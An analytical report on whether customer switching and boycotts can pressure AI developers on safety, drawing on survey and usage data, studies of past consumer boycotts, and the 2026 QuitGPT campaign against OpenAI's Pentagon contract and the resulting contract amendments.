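Losing users hurts a company less when the market is growing fast. ChatGPT's share of daily users fell from 89 to about 79 percent over the period, but its daily users more than tripled, from 122 million to 392 million. Daniel McCarthy, one of the researchers, saw the same pattern just after the Pentagon contract, when OpenAI's active users were roughly flat while Anthropic's rose sharply, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026). Once growth slows, a company will find it harder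 to replace customers lost to rivals with newcomers. Apptopia's data already show some displacement, with ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spending 13.5 percent less time in ChatGPT over the next month.

Several things discourage users from switching. An assistant accumulates a user's past conversations, preferences and files, which Zou notes makes leaving harder. First impressions also last. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, people who had started with ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it at 4.16 out of 5, while those who had come to it from another assistant rated it at 2.82. Morning Consult's *Our Best Intel* found that contentment with one's current AI was the only barrier to switching that was rising noticeably, to about 29 percent. Google has begun connecting Gemini to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, and users who come to rely on those connections would lose them by leaving.

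### Business customers

Companies have more money to withdraw than individual users, and many already pay a rival developer. Ramp, which tracks AI adoption through its business customers' spending, found that 43.8 percent of them paid Anthropic in September 2026 and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. Only 55.9 percent paid for any AI, so at least 28.5 percent, or about half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both companies.

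Contracts don't seem to do much to stop customers from switching. From what customers have told Ramp, they have more bargaining power than the developers, who offer discounts to those who agree to spend more. Ramp also finds that switching between models is getting easier.

However, one percent of firms account for 80 percent of what Ramp's customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. A few large buyers who insisted on a safety term in their contracts could therefore put more pressure on the two companies than thousands of small firms that cancelled.

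*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines how businesses choose models. It uses records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, and from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The most-used model on OpenRouter usually kept its position for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point during 2025. The ten most popular models at the end of the year had together held 20 percent of the market four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier.

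Firms rely on multiple AI models less than survey answers suggest. In a survey reported in CRA's *Contested Ground*, business leaders said they worked with several providers at once. In the usage data, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 to 50 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms sent over 90 percent of their work to a single model. The other models were probably experiments or backups. Having a backup still makes a firm's threat to leave more believable, because the firm has already connected to the alternative.

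Businesses seem less sensitive to price than consumers. Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate, which they call preliminary, is that a 10 percent price rise reduces a model's usage at a given provider by a little over 10 percent in the short run. Models with openly published weights cost about 90 percent less than closed models of similar measured ability, yet they handled under 30 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter. Customers who choose closed models must be paying for something that the ability tests don't measure. That could include security or trust in the supplier, but it could equally be speed, convenience or performance on a particular job.

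### What people would pay for privacy

Zou's survey included an experiment on demand for privacy. In each of six choices, people picked one of two imaginary AI plans, or neither. The plans varied at random in monthly price and in whether staff reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. A direct test of demand for safety would use the same design but vary price and how carefully the developer tested its models.

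Zou estimated the dollar value of each feature by comparing its effect on people's choices with the effect of adding a dollar to the monthly bill. Ruling out human review made people about 11.6 percentage points more likely to choose a plan, while each extra dollar made them about 1 point less likely to choose it. Avoiding human review was therefore worth about $11.20 a month, compared with $6.46 for avoiding sponsored answers and $2.97 for keeping conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

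These sums are large compared with what people say AI is worth to them. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a Stanford working paper, reports that Americans asked in March 2026 wanted an average of $124.50 to give up chatbots for a month, but the median was only $11.40. It is hard to believe that a typical user would pay nearly as much to keep staff from reading their chats as they would accept to lose the chatbot altogether. People in an experiment spend imaginary money, and Zou treats the figures as a guide to which features matter more than others.

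Over 80 percent of the users in Zou's survey were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Roughly 60 percent didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. Those who did know used, on average, 0.34 more of the five protective tools the survey asked about, such as temporary chats and deleting one's history. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more. These are correlations, and people may learn a company's policy while looking for privacy settings. But if knowledge is part of the cause, a campaign that tells people what a company does could change more behaviour than one that makes them more worried.

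Trust is a weak guide to market share. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59 percent trusted Claude more, as did 66 percent of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini. Yet Claude was the main assistant for only 7 percent of users, compared with 58 percent for ChatGPT and 25 percent for Gemini. Much of the trust in Claude may also result from people choosing to use it. Among its users, 76 percent put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 percent of people who knew of it but didn't use it.

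Even the 18 percent figure probably overstates the demand for safety, because privacy protects the person who pays for it, while tests for biological weapons mostly protect other people. Awan and colleagues asked users about nine reasons for choosing an assistant, including answer quality, speed, design and price, but not safety. The closest was agreement with the assistant's content policy. It mattered most to users of xAI's Grok, which attracts people who find its rivals too restrictive. Only 26 Grok users answered, but they preferred fewer safeguards.

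### What safeguards cost a developer

Users with little loyalty to an AI service can easily leave a company that breaks a safety promise, but they can just as easily leave one whose safeguards delay its models, raise their price or make them refuse more requests. Customers notice delays, higher prices and refusals without a campaign to point them out, but they may never hear about a broken promise.

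Delaying a release hurts a developer because customers switch when new models come out. If the top model keeps its place for only a few months, a six-week delay like the one Anthropic disclosed in November could use up much of the time a model would have led.

Developers would also find it difficult to pass the cost of safety on to subscribers. If a company raised a $20 plan to $22 and lost 46 percent of its subscribers, its revenue from them would fall by about 41 percent. In surveys, fewer people say they would leave, even over a larger increase. When Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users about a 25 percent price rise, 44 percent said they would keep their plan, 22 percent would downgrade, 20 percent would switch to a competitor and 15 percent would stop using AI tools. But the sample was small and made up of enthusiasts, and the question was hypothetical. In either case, a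 developer has to pay for most of its safety work from its profits or its investors' money.

Some safeguards are themselves unwelcome to users. Safety frameworks often call for companies to monitor use, and an automatic filter may pass suspicious conversations to a person to check. Human review is what Zou's respondents would pay most to avoid.

Researchers have studied refusals the most. Excessive refusals and censorship were the second most common frustration in the open-ended answers that Awan and colleagues collected, at 15 percent, behind invented facts at 22 percent. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured what users do after a refusal. A model's output is partly random, so it may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this as a natural experiment, comparing how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer.

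The study had enough data for precise estimates in 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven of them, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation, with the largest effect for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect, and in one of these, persistent users seem to have tried again. All the models are now old, and ending a conversation is very different from cancelling a subscription.

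People also rate refusals lower when they compare models, which suggests that customers may not reward caution. Kireyev cites a 2025 analysis by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. When a model refused on ethical grounds, the share of comparisons it won fell from 36 to 8 percent, although the analysis didn't adjust for differences between the requests. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were less satisfied with a refusal than with an answer the AI had made up.

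Popularity can be a bad guide to safety even when the user is the one at risk. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared raters' preferences among medical answers with their ratings of how harmless and accurate the answers were. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a high preference score, but 18 percent of its harmlessness ratings were failing ones. The models didn't all answer the same questions, so the results can't be used to rank them.

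How a model refuses matters considerably to users. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that users prefer a partial answer to a flat refusal. The style of response explained about 22 percent of the variation in how ethically appropriate people thought it was, while the asker's intent explained almost none. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, adding an explanation to an occasional refusal raised average satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. Developers so have a commercial reason to make their filters precise and their refusals polite. A narrow filter on questions about making pathogens, which few customers ask, should drive away far fewer users than general caution would.

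## How boycotts change companies: evidence from other industries

Few customers seem to leave an AI company over safety on their own, but an organised boycott might persuade more of them to. Researchers have studied boycotts of food, beer, cars and clothing for decades. Roughly a quarter to a third of the boycotts that reach the national press win some concession, usually without hurting sales much.

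### From a grievance to a decision

A long campaign against StarKist tuna, then owned by Heinz, shows the steps:

1. Campaigners have a grievance. The Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, objected that tuna nets were killing dolphins.
2. They name a target. The institute singled out Heinz instead of blaming the whole industry.
3. Customers have an easy substitute, in this case another brand of tuna or no tuna at all.
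4. The press covers the dispute.
5. The company loses sales, reputation or both.
6. Managers decide whether changing the practice would cost more than defending it. In 1990 Heinz announced that StarKist would stop buying tuna caught in ways that harmed dolphins.

*Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) reports that the institute's director did not expect to reduce Heinz's revenue noticeably. Heinz marketed itself as caring and health-conscious, and he wanted to brand it the world's largest slaughterer of dolphins.

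Boycotts usually change companies more through press coverage and the threat to reputation than through lost sales. Northwestern University management professor Brayden King says in *Do Boycotts Work?*, from the university's Institute for Policy Research, that media attention predicts success better than the number of people who sign a petition or stop buying. Shoppers tend to stick to their habits, and many boycotters were never customers. Animal-rights activists who boycott KFC, for instance, take little revenue from it. Customers can also leave the sacrifice to others, since one lost sale makes no difference. Campaigners have adapted by focusing less on cutting sales and more on getting criticism of the company into the news, a shift documented by Monroe Friedman, who wrote a history of consumer boycotts.

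A damaged reputation can harm a company's relations with employees and politicians as well as customers. King points out in Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* that a media spectacle can hurt morale and recruitment. Politicians return a larger share of campaign contributions from boycotted companies, according to the study described in Corporations and Health's *Blacklisted Businesses*. Boycott researchers writing in Fortune (2016) reported that targets can also lose government contracts.

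*Strategic Guidelines for Responding to Consumer Boycotts* (Garrett, 1987) draws on interviews with managers at 23 targeted companies and leaders of 24 boycotts, from 30 campaigns in the early 1980s. The managers advised giving way quickly if the complaint was fair, and otherwise getting the company's side into the press before the boycotters dominated the coverage. Many of the leaders said they had called a boycott only because the company had ignored them. These accounts come from people involved in the disputes and may be biased, but they suggest that managers consider whether they can defend a practice in public as well as what the boycott is costing them.

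### How often companies give in

In an early count of 90 American boycotts between 1970 and 1980, Friedman found that about a quarter at least partly achieved their aims. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied boycotts that major national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. According to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, 53 of the 144 companies in that sample (37 percent) gave in. Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports a rate of about 25 percent from a later study of the same period. Some boycotts have several targets, so the rate may depend on whether one counts campaigns or companies.

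Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of press coverage. Coverage had a stronger effect on companies whose reputation had recently declined, while an earlier fall in sales made no significant difference. King concludes that managers fear for their reputation more than their revenue. But the evidence is a correlation, and a shocking grievance could both attract reporters and embarrass managers into changing course, in which case the correlation would overstate the effect of coverage.

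Concessions also vary in size. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota logo on his tooth. Toyota withdrew it and announced a 35 percent increase in its minority-spending budget. Dropping an advertisement costs a carmaker very little. In *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*, Soule (2021) distinguishes between concrete concessions, symbolic concessions and mere gestures. A success rate that counts any kind of concession overstates how often companies give up something valuable.

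### What happens to the share price

King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, measured investors' reactions to 133 boycotts, with 177 targets in the main analysis. He wanted to separate the effect of the boycott from ordinary movements in the market, so he calculated an "abnormal return" for each company:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return that day and M is the market's. α and β describe how the share followed the market over an earlier 239-day period. Suppose a share normally moves exactly with the market (α = 0, β = 1). If it falls 0.5 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent, its abnormal return is −1.5 percent.

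Companies lost an average of 0.46 percent of their market value over the day of the announcement and the day after. The loss is statistically significant but small, about $460 million for a company worth $100 billion. Large companies lost more, while companies with plenty of cash or a good reputation lost less. No feature of the campaign itself, such as its size or whether it held demonstrations, significantly affected this first reaction.

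The campaign's features did affect how long coverage lasted. Boycotts run by large organisations got over ten times as much follow-up coverage as those run by informal groups, and a celebrity's support roughly quadrupled it. Boycotts of the companies ranked most admired by Fortune magazine got 4.4 times as much as boycotts of unranked companies. A good reputation therefore protects a company at first but draws more coverage later. Combined with King's earlier finding, this suggests that the most promising target is a famous company whose reputation has begun to slip.

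Continued coverage hurt the share price, but the damage was concentrated in the few boycotts that stayed in the news. The average target got 0.59 follow-up articles in six months, across five newspapers. In the paper, each article that had already appeared made the reaction to a new day of coverage worse by 0.63 percentage points, but with average past coverage the predicted reaction was a slight rise. Kellogg's summary simplifies this to an average fall of 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage.

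### Good works instead of concessions

A company can also try to repair its reputation without changing the practice people objected to. McDonnell and King compared 221 boycotted companies with 221 others of similar size and reputation that had been issuing a similar number of press releases about their good works, such as charity, education and environmental programmes.

In the six months after the boycott began, the boycotted companies' average rose from 2.4 press releases about good deeds to 3.4, while the comparison group's fell slightly, from 2.6 to about 2.4. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12 percent higher rate of these releases. None of the releases after a boycott mentioned it. The companies were no more likely than before to announce a donation, and the sums were not significantly larger, so they seem to have publicised more good deeds but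 not more generous ones.

An AI developer under pressure over a military contract could likewise announce a research grant or a new safety programme and leave the contract unchanged.

### Four boycotts with different results

The sales figures for individual boycotts point in opposite directions.

| Boycott | Effect on the business | Duration | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, January 2017 | Hundreds of thousands of users left | Within days; lasting effect unclear | Its chief executive left a presidential council |
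| Goya, July 2020 | Sales rose 22% | Gone within three weeks | No policy |
| Facebook, July 2020 | Revenue kept growing | One month, longer for some advertisers | Several content rules |
| Bud Light, April 2023 | Sales fell 28% in three months | No recovery by November 2026 | No written rule |

Goya, a Latin American food brand, faced a boycott after its chief executive, Robert Unanue, praised President Trump. Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", a campaign to buy Goya products. Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu (2022), in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, measured the effect using household purchase records. The boycott received far more posts and news coverage than the buycott, but sales rose overall, and by 56.4 percent in heavily Republican counties. Latino households, Goya's core customers, did not cut their purchases.

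Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023) explains that only about 7 percent of American households bought Goya regularly, so few could boycott it, but anyone could buy a can of beans to protest the boycott. Some loyal customers also had no close substitute for products such as its adobo seasoning. In a comment on the study, Bronnenberg and Dubé (2023) warn that other things could have raised sales. Goya had just announced a large food donation, and Trump and his daughter posed with its products, which gave it free advertising.

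They also argue that sales may be the wrong measure, because the boycotters wanted the board to discipline Unanue, and it censured him within months. But the censure is weak evidence that the boycott worked, because it came in January 2021, just after he had publicly disputed the result of the presidential election, which gave the board a new reason to act.

Bud Light's customers boycotted it in 2023 over a promotion with a transgender influencer, and they could easily switch to other light beers on the same shelf. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) found that sales fell by 28 percent over the first three months, with larger losses in Republican counties. The company's attempt to calm its critics annoyed people who might have defended it, so no buycott offset the losses. Everything PR News' *Has Bud Light Recovered?* (2026) cites an estimate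 that Bud Light will sell 19.6 percent less beer in the United States in 2026 than in 2024. The boycott can't explain all of this, since the brand was already in decline before 2023. Bud Light's owner, Anheuser-Busch, also kept part of the business, since it owns Michelob Ultra, which has overtaken Bud Light.

Despite its losses, Bud Light's owner had no rule to change. MASB's *The Bud Light “Brand Divorce” Part 4* argues that this wasn't really a boycott, because nobody made demands that the company could have met to end it. Customers stayed away even after the company put two marketing executives on leave.

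Uber is closer to the AI case, because its users could delete one app and install another in minutes. They accused the company of trying to profit from a protest against Trump's order barring certain refugees and immigrants. Uber told investors that "hundreds of thousands of consumers" had stopped using it within days, a small share of its tens of millions of users, in the listing document quoted in Gizmodo's *Here's What Could Sink Uber, According to Uber*. Its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, soon left Trump's business council, but Uber's staff had also been pressing him to leave. Uber's share of the American market fell from 78 to 67 percent over the two years to February 2019, according to Donnelly. Uber also faced a string of scandals and stronger competition from Lyft in those years, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole fall to the boycott.

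Civil-rights groups asked Facebook's customers, its advertisers, to stop buying ads in July 2020 because they thought the company did too little about hate speech. More than 1,000 agreed, but Facebook had over nine million advertisers, most of them small, and its revenue that quarter was 22 percent higher than a year earlier. Its shares fell about 8 percent in one day when Unilever joined the boycott, then recovered within two weeks.

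Nevertheless, Facebook widened its ban on hateful ads as large advertisers were joining the boycott, and in October it banned Holocaust denial, as the campaigners had asked. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had told staff that he would not change policies over a threat to a small percentage of revenue, and he attributed the October ban to rising antisemitism. Civil-rights auditors, who began their work before the boycott, had also been pressing for stricter rules. The boycott probably helped, but it is hard to say how much. In January 2025 the company, by then called Meta, loosened its rules on hateful speech.

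### Lost sales and concessions are different outcomes

Facebook changed rules while its revenue grew. Bud Light lost a large part of its sales, but no one got a new policy. Some boycotts target companies that can't meet the demand. When Americans boycotted French wine in 2003 over France's opposition to the Iraq war, sales fell by 13 percent on average over six months, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Would Boycotting BP Do Any Good?* French foreign policy, which winemakers do not set, did not change.

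A boycott can both reduce sales and change a company's policy when the buyers are large and the demand is specific. Soule reports that Fruit of the Loom lost $50 million in sales during a 2009 boycott over a factory closure in Honduras. Dozens of universities had ended their licensing deals with its Russell brand, and the company agreed to open a new factory and rehire the workers. AI developers depend on a few very large business customers, so this boycott may be a better precedent for them than a campaign among individual subscribers.

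### Why famous boycotts mislead

People remember the boycotts that worked. Baron (2003) suspected that data on every attempt would show that most failed. The researchers' samples are also biased toward successes, though less so, because they include only boycotts that a national newspaper reported. If only one boycott in four gets such coverage, a quarter of those succeed, and all the boycotts without coverage fail, the true success rate would be about 6 percent.

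Success rates can also understate the effect of boycotts, because a company that gives in to a private threat never appears in the data. The rates therefore cover only public disputes, in which the company has usually already refused once.

Most of the systematic evidence is also old, from samples that end in 2005, before social media made it easy to call a boycott. King suggested in 2017 that companies might now do better to wait boycotts out, because so many campaigns compete for attention that each soon drops out of the news.

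### Conditions that favour success

The third and fourth conditions below have the best statistical support. The others rest more on single cases, interviews or reasoning. Readers can check whether a boycott of an AI company meets each condition.

1. The campaign names one company and asks for something that company can do by itself. A demand to delete a clause from a usage policy qualifies, and general anger about AI does not.
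2. Customers can switch at once to a service about as good. The people who join must also have been using the product, and preferably paying for it.
3. Coverage lasts. A month after the start, national outlets should still be reporting on the boycott and the reason for it.
4. The company's reputation was already falling. Surveys from before the dispute are the best evidence, because later ones may only reflect the boycott.
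5. An established organisation runs the campaign and keeps it in the news, for example with demonstrations or well-known supporters.
6. Supporters don't replace the customers who leave. This requires figures for new sign-ups as well as cancellations, over months instead of days.
7. Giving in costs the company less than holding out. For an AI developer, that means comparing the value of the disputed contract or release with the revenue, staff and goodwill it stands to lose.

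## The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT over the Pentagon contract

The boycott of ChatGPT targeted a famous product that users could replace in minutes, and the press covered it heavily. Within three days of OpenAI announcing a contract with the Pentagon, the company had agreed to new wording for it, and Claude had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American app chart. It is less clear how much of this the boycotters caused, because their campaign had begun over something else, OpenAI's own staff were objecting at the same time, and Claude was already growing quickly.

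### From political donations to a Pentagon contract

The campaign, called QuitGPT, began before the contract, after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. By early February 2026 the organisers were asking people to cancel ChatGPT over those donations and the use of OpenAI's models by Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported more than 17,000 early sign-ups.

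Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025, and Claude was already running on classified networks. Its contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person involved. The Pentagon now insisted on being allowed "any lawful use" of Claude.

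On 26 February, Amodei refused to drop the two limits (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though he supported partly autonomous ones and thought that fully autonomous ones might one day be vital.

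The Pentagon had threatened to drop Anthropic, to designate it a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. The designation lets the Pentagon bar a supplier's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

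On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would make the designation. Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users accused OpenAI of opportunism because Altman had earlier supported Anthropic's stand. OpenAI said it opposed the designation and had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

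QuitGPT quickly made the contract its main grievance. It said on its website that OpenAI had agreed to uses "including killer robots and mass surveillance", according to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'*. OpenAI said its contract ruled out both, and on 2 March it announced additional wording on surveillance. The next day, demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, and Hegseth signed the formal decision against Anthropic.

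### What changed in the contract

OpenAI released extracts from the contract but not the full text. The table compares the extracts from 28 February with the additions from 2 March, both published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| Subject | 28 February | 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information; intelligence work must follow existing law | Adds a ban on intentional domestic surveillance |
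| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | Adds that the ban covers deliberate tracking or monitoring with such data |
| The National Security Agency (NSA) and other Pentagon intelligence agencies | Not mentioned | The Pentagon "affirmed" that they will not use the service without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | The AI may not direct them independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |
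| Technical limits | OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safeguards, and its security-cleared staff are involved | No change |

The most substantial change concerns purchased data. The original wording covered only "private information", which would have left out location records, browsing histories and financial details bought from data brokers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Amodei had objected to the purchase of such data in his refusal. OpenAI's head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, had told a user on X that the Pentagon had no legal authority to collect or analyse it at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) shows that she was wrong, citing a declassified 2022 intelligence report on the government's purchases.

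Critics thought the new wording still allowed too much surveillance. It bans only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, and American intelligence agencies have long argued that they may lawfully collect Americans' data incidentally while spying on foreigners. The wording also doesn't define surveillance, and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would apply the word to building dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases. Carson was not neutral, since he co-founded a political fund that Anthropic partly finances, but a former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI raised a similar concern about the word "intentional".

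The restriction on the NSA may be weaker than the rest. OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed it, but it does not appear in either clause OpenAI quoted. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that only publishing the contract would settle the matter. Mulligan said she was not obliged to share the wording and would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place.

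The weapons clause did not change, although it depends partly on policies that the Pentagon writes for itself. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force at signing, even if they change later. But the published extracts give a version date only for the directive on testing autonomous weapons.

OpenAI puts more weight on its technical limits. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model installed on the weapon itself, and it supplies its models only through the cloud, where it can check how people use them. This limit doesn't depend on how a lawyer reads "intentional", but outsiders cannot check whether it works. Altman also told staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the technology.

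The amendment closed a gap in the published wording, but nobody outside the two organisations can tell how firmly it binds the Pentagon. When Axios reported the change, OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on the language but had not formally signed it.

### The first week's numbers

The most quoted statistic about the boycott is a 295 percent rise in uninstalls, from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that Americans removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. Sensor Tower did not publish the number of uninstalls, so the figure does not show what share of users left.

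Comparing two single days can exaggerate a change. Over the four days to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days, which adds up to about eight extra days' worth of uninstalls. Uninstalling the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and some people may have kept using ChatGPT in a browser.

Other measures moved much less. ChatGPT's American downloads rose by 14 percent on Friday and fell by 13 percent on Saturday, which returned them to about Thursday's level. Daily American users fell by 13 percent on Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday, but were still only 2 percent below the previous Monday, so much of the fall may have been an ordinary weekend dip. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose by 3 percent on Monday 2 March.

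People expressed their anger more readily in reviews. One-star ratings for ChatGPT rose by 775 percent on Saturday, and users left more than 5,000 on Monday.

Claude gained more than ChatGPT visibly lost. Claude's American downloads rose by 37 percent on Friday and 51 percent on Saturday, doubling in two days, and on Monday they passed ChatGPT's for the first time. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's, so a 10 percent gain for Claude equalled less than 0.2 percent of ChatGPT's users.

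The timing also suggests that many people were rewarding Anthropic more than punishing OpenAI. Claude's downloads were already climbing on Friday, when the news was about Anthropic's refusal and Trump's response. Altman didn't announce OpenAI's deal until late that day. In research on other industries, this would count partly as a "buycott".

### How many people took part

QuitGPT's own count of participants grew from 1.5 million at the start of March to 2.5 million within days. TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation* traced the larger number to the campaign's website, which described it only as people who had "taken action". The organisers estimated it from site signatures, social media shares and app-use data. The total could therefore include people who shared a post but kept a paid subscription, and could count people twice if they both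 signed and shared. Some reports nevertheless treated both figures as the number of people who had stopped using ChatGPT.

Even if everyone in the total had left, the loss would have been small next to ChatGPT's audience. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users at the time:

2.5 million ÷ 900 million = 0.28 percent

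The loss of revenue could have been larger in proportion, because most users pay nothing. Suppose that all 2.5 million were different people, that each paid $20 a month, and that they all stayed away for a year:

2.5 million × $20 × 12 = $600 million

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so this loss would have been between 4 and 5 percent of it. A company would notice such a loss but could survive it. The actual loss from the people QuitGPT counted must have been far smaller, since many of them only shared a post or had never paid. The calculation leaves out anyone who quit without telling the campaign.

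The organisers claim far fewer cancellations. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by the nonprofit Psst.org, they estimate that they directly caused more than 200,000. At $20 a month each, those subscriptions would be worth $48 million a year, or about 0.4 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The number of cancellations is also small compared with the roughly three to six million subscribers who would leave each month at the usual rate of turnover.

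They put the rise in uninstalls at almost 600 percent, about twice Sensor Tower's figure. They also say the cancellations cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, so no market price could show this. The estimate would also require investors to value each dollar of lost annual revenue at about $31. Psst.org says it did not verify any of these numbers.

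### The months after the surge

Claude kept many of its gains after March, while OpenAI also continued to grow. The download figures and shares below come from Apptopia, via Big Technology. OpenAI gave the 1.2 billion figure, which covers all its products, at its developer conference on 29 September.

| Measure | Early 2026 | March | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's monthly US downloads | About 670,000 (January) | 7.42 million | 3.26 million |
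| Claude's share of AI apps' daily users | 1.4% (January) | – | 14.9% |
| ChatGPT's share of AI apps' daily users | 41.8% (January) | – | 30.7% |
| OpenAI's weekly users | Over 900 million (ChatGPT, about 1 March) | – | 1.2 billion |

By September, Claude's downloads had fallen by more than half from their peak but were still almost five times as high as in January. The fall doesn't mean Claude was losing users, because each month's downloads mostly add to its existing users.

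Claude took few downloads from its rivals at first. Between January and March, its monthly downloads rose by 6.75 million, while those of all AI apps together rose by 6.46 million. The other apps' combined monthly downloads therefore fell by about 290,000, or roughly 4 for every 100 that Claude gained.

The number of people paying for Claude rose by roughly 75 percent between January and mid-May, according to the analytics firm Indagari, which tracks card payments by about 28 million American consumers. *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that growth continued after a spike in March, but that ChatGPT was still better than Claude at keeping new users.

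ChatGPT gained users even as its market share fell. Sensor Tower, which defines the market differently from Apptopia, put ChatGPT's share at a record low of 46.4 percent at the end of May. ChatGPT's monthly users had grown by 62 percent in a year (Pearl, 2026, *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*), while Claude's had grown by 640 percent from a much smaller base.

Several changes unrelated to the Pentagon helped Claude or hurt ChatGPT over these months:

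- Claude was already climbing. It ranked 124th in Apple's American chart on 28 January and 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl adverts mocked ChatGPT's plans for advertising. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that it then stayed in the top ten, although Sensor Tower's data have it more than 20 places below first on 22 February.
- ChatGPT began showing adverts early in the year, which gave some users another reason to leave.
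- Anthropic released new models and a feature for importing memories from other assistants, which made switching easier.
- Google's Gemini was growing too. It held 27.7 percent of the market in Sensor Tower's May figures, against Claude's 10.3 percent.

According to Similarweb, ChatGPT's share of visits to the leading assistants' websites fell from 79 to 57 percent, while Claude's rose from 2 to 9.6 percent. Claude's gain was only about a third of ChatGPT's loss, so most of the lost share went to assistants that the dispute did not promote.

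The dispute is the best explanation for the jump in Claude's downloads at the end of February, because the daily figures closely follow the news. It explains much less of Claude's position in September, after six months of new products and advertising had also shaped people's choices. There is no comparison group for estimating how Claude would have grown without the dispute. Consumer subscriptions brought in only about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue early in the year, so the boycott can account for little of the company's overall growth.

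### Why OpenAI changed the wording

Altman approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, to rework the contract. In a message to staff that he later posted on X, Altman said OpenAI shouldn't have rushed to announce the deal on a Friday, and that it "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He also said he wanted to make the point about civil liberties especially clear because there had been so much focus on it. This is fairly direct evidence that the backlash caused the amendment, but only part of the backlash came from customers.

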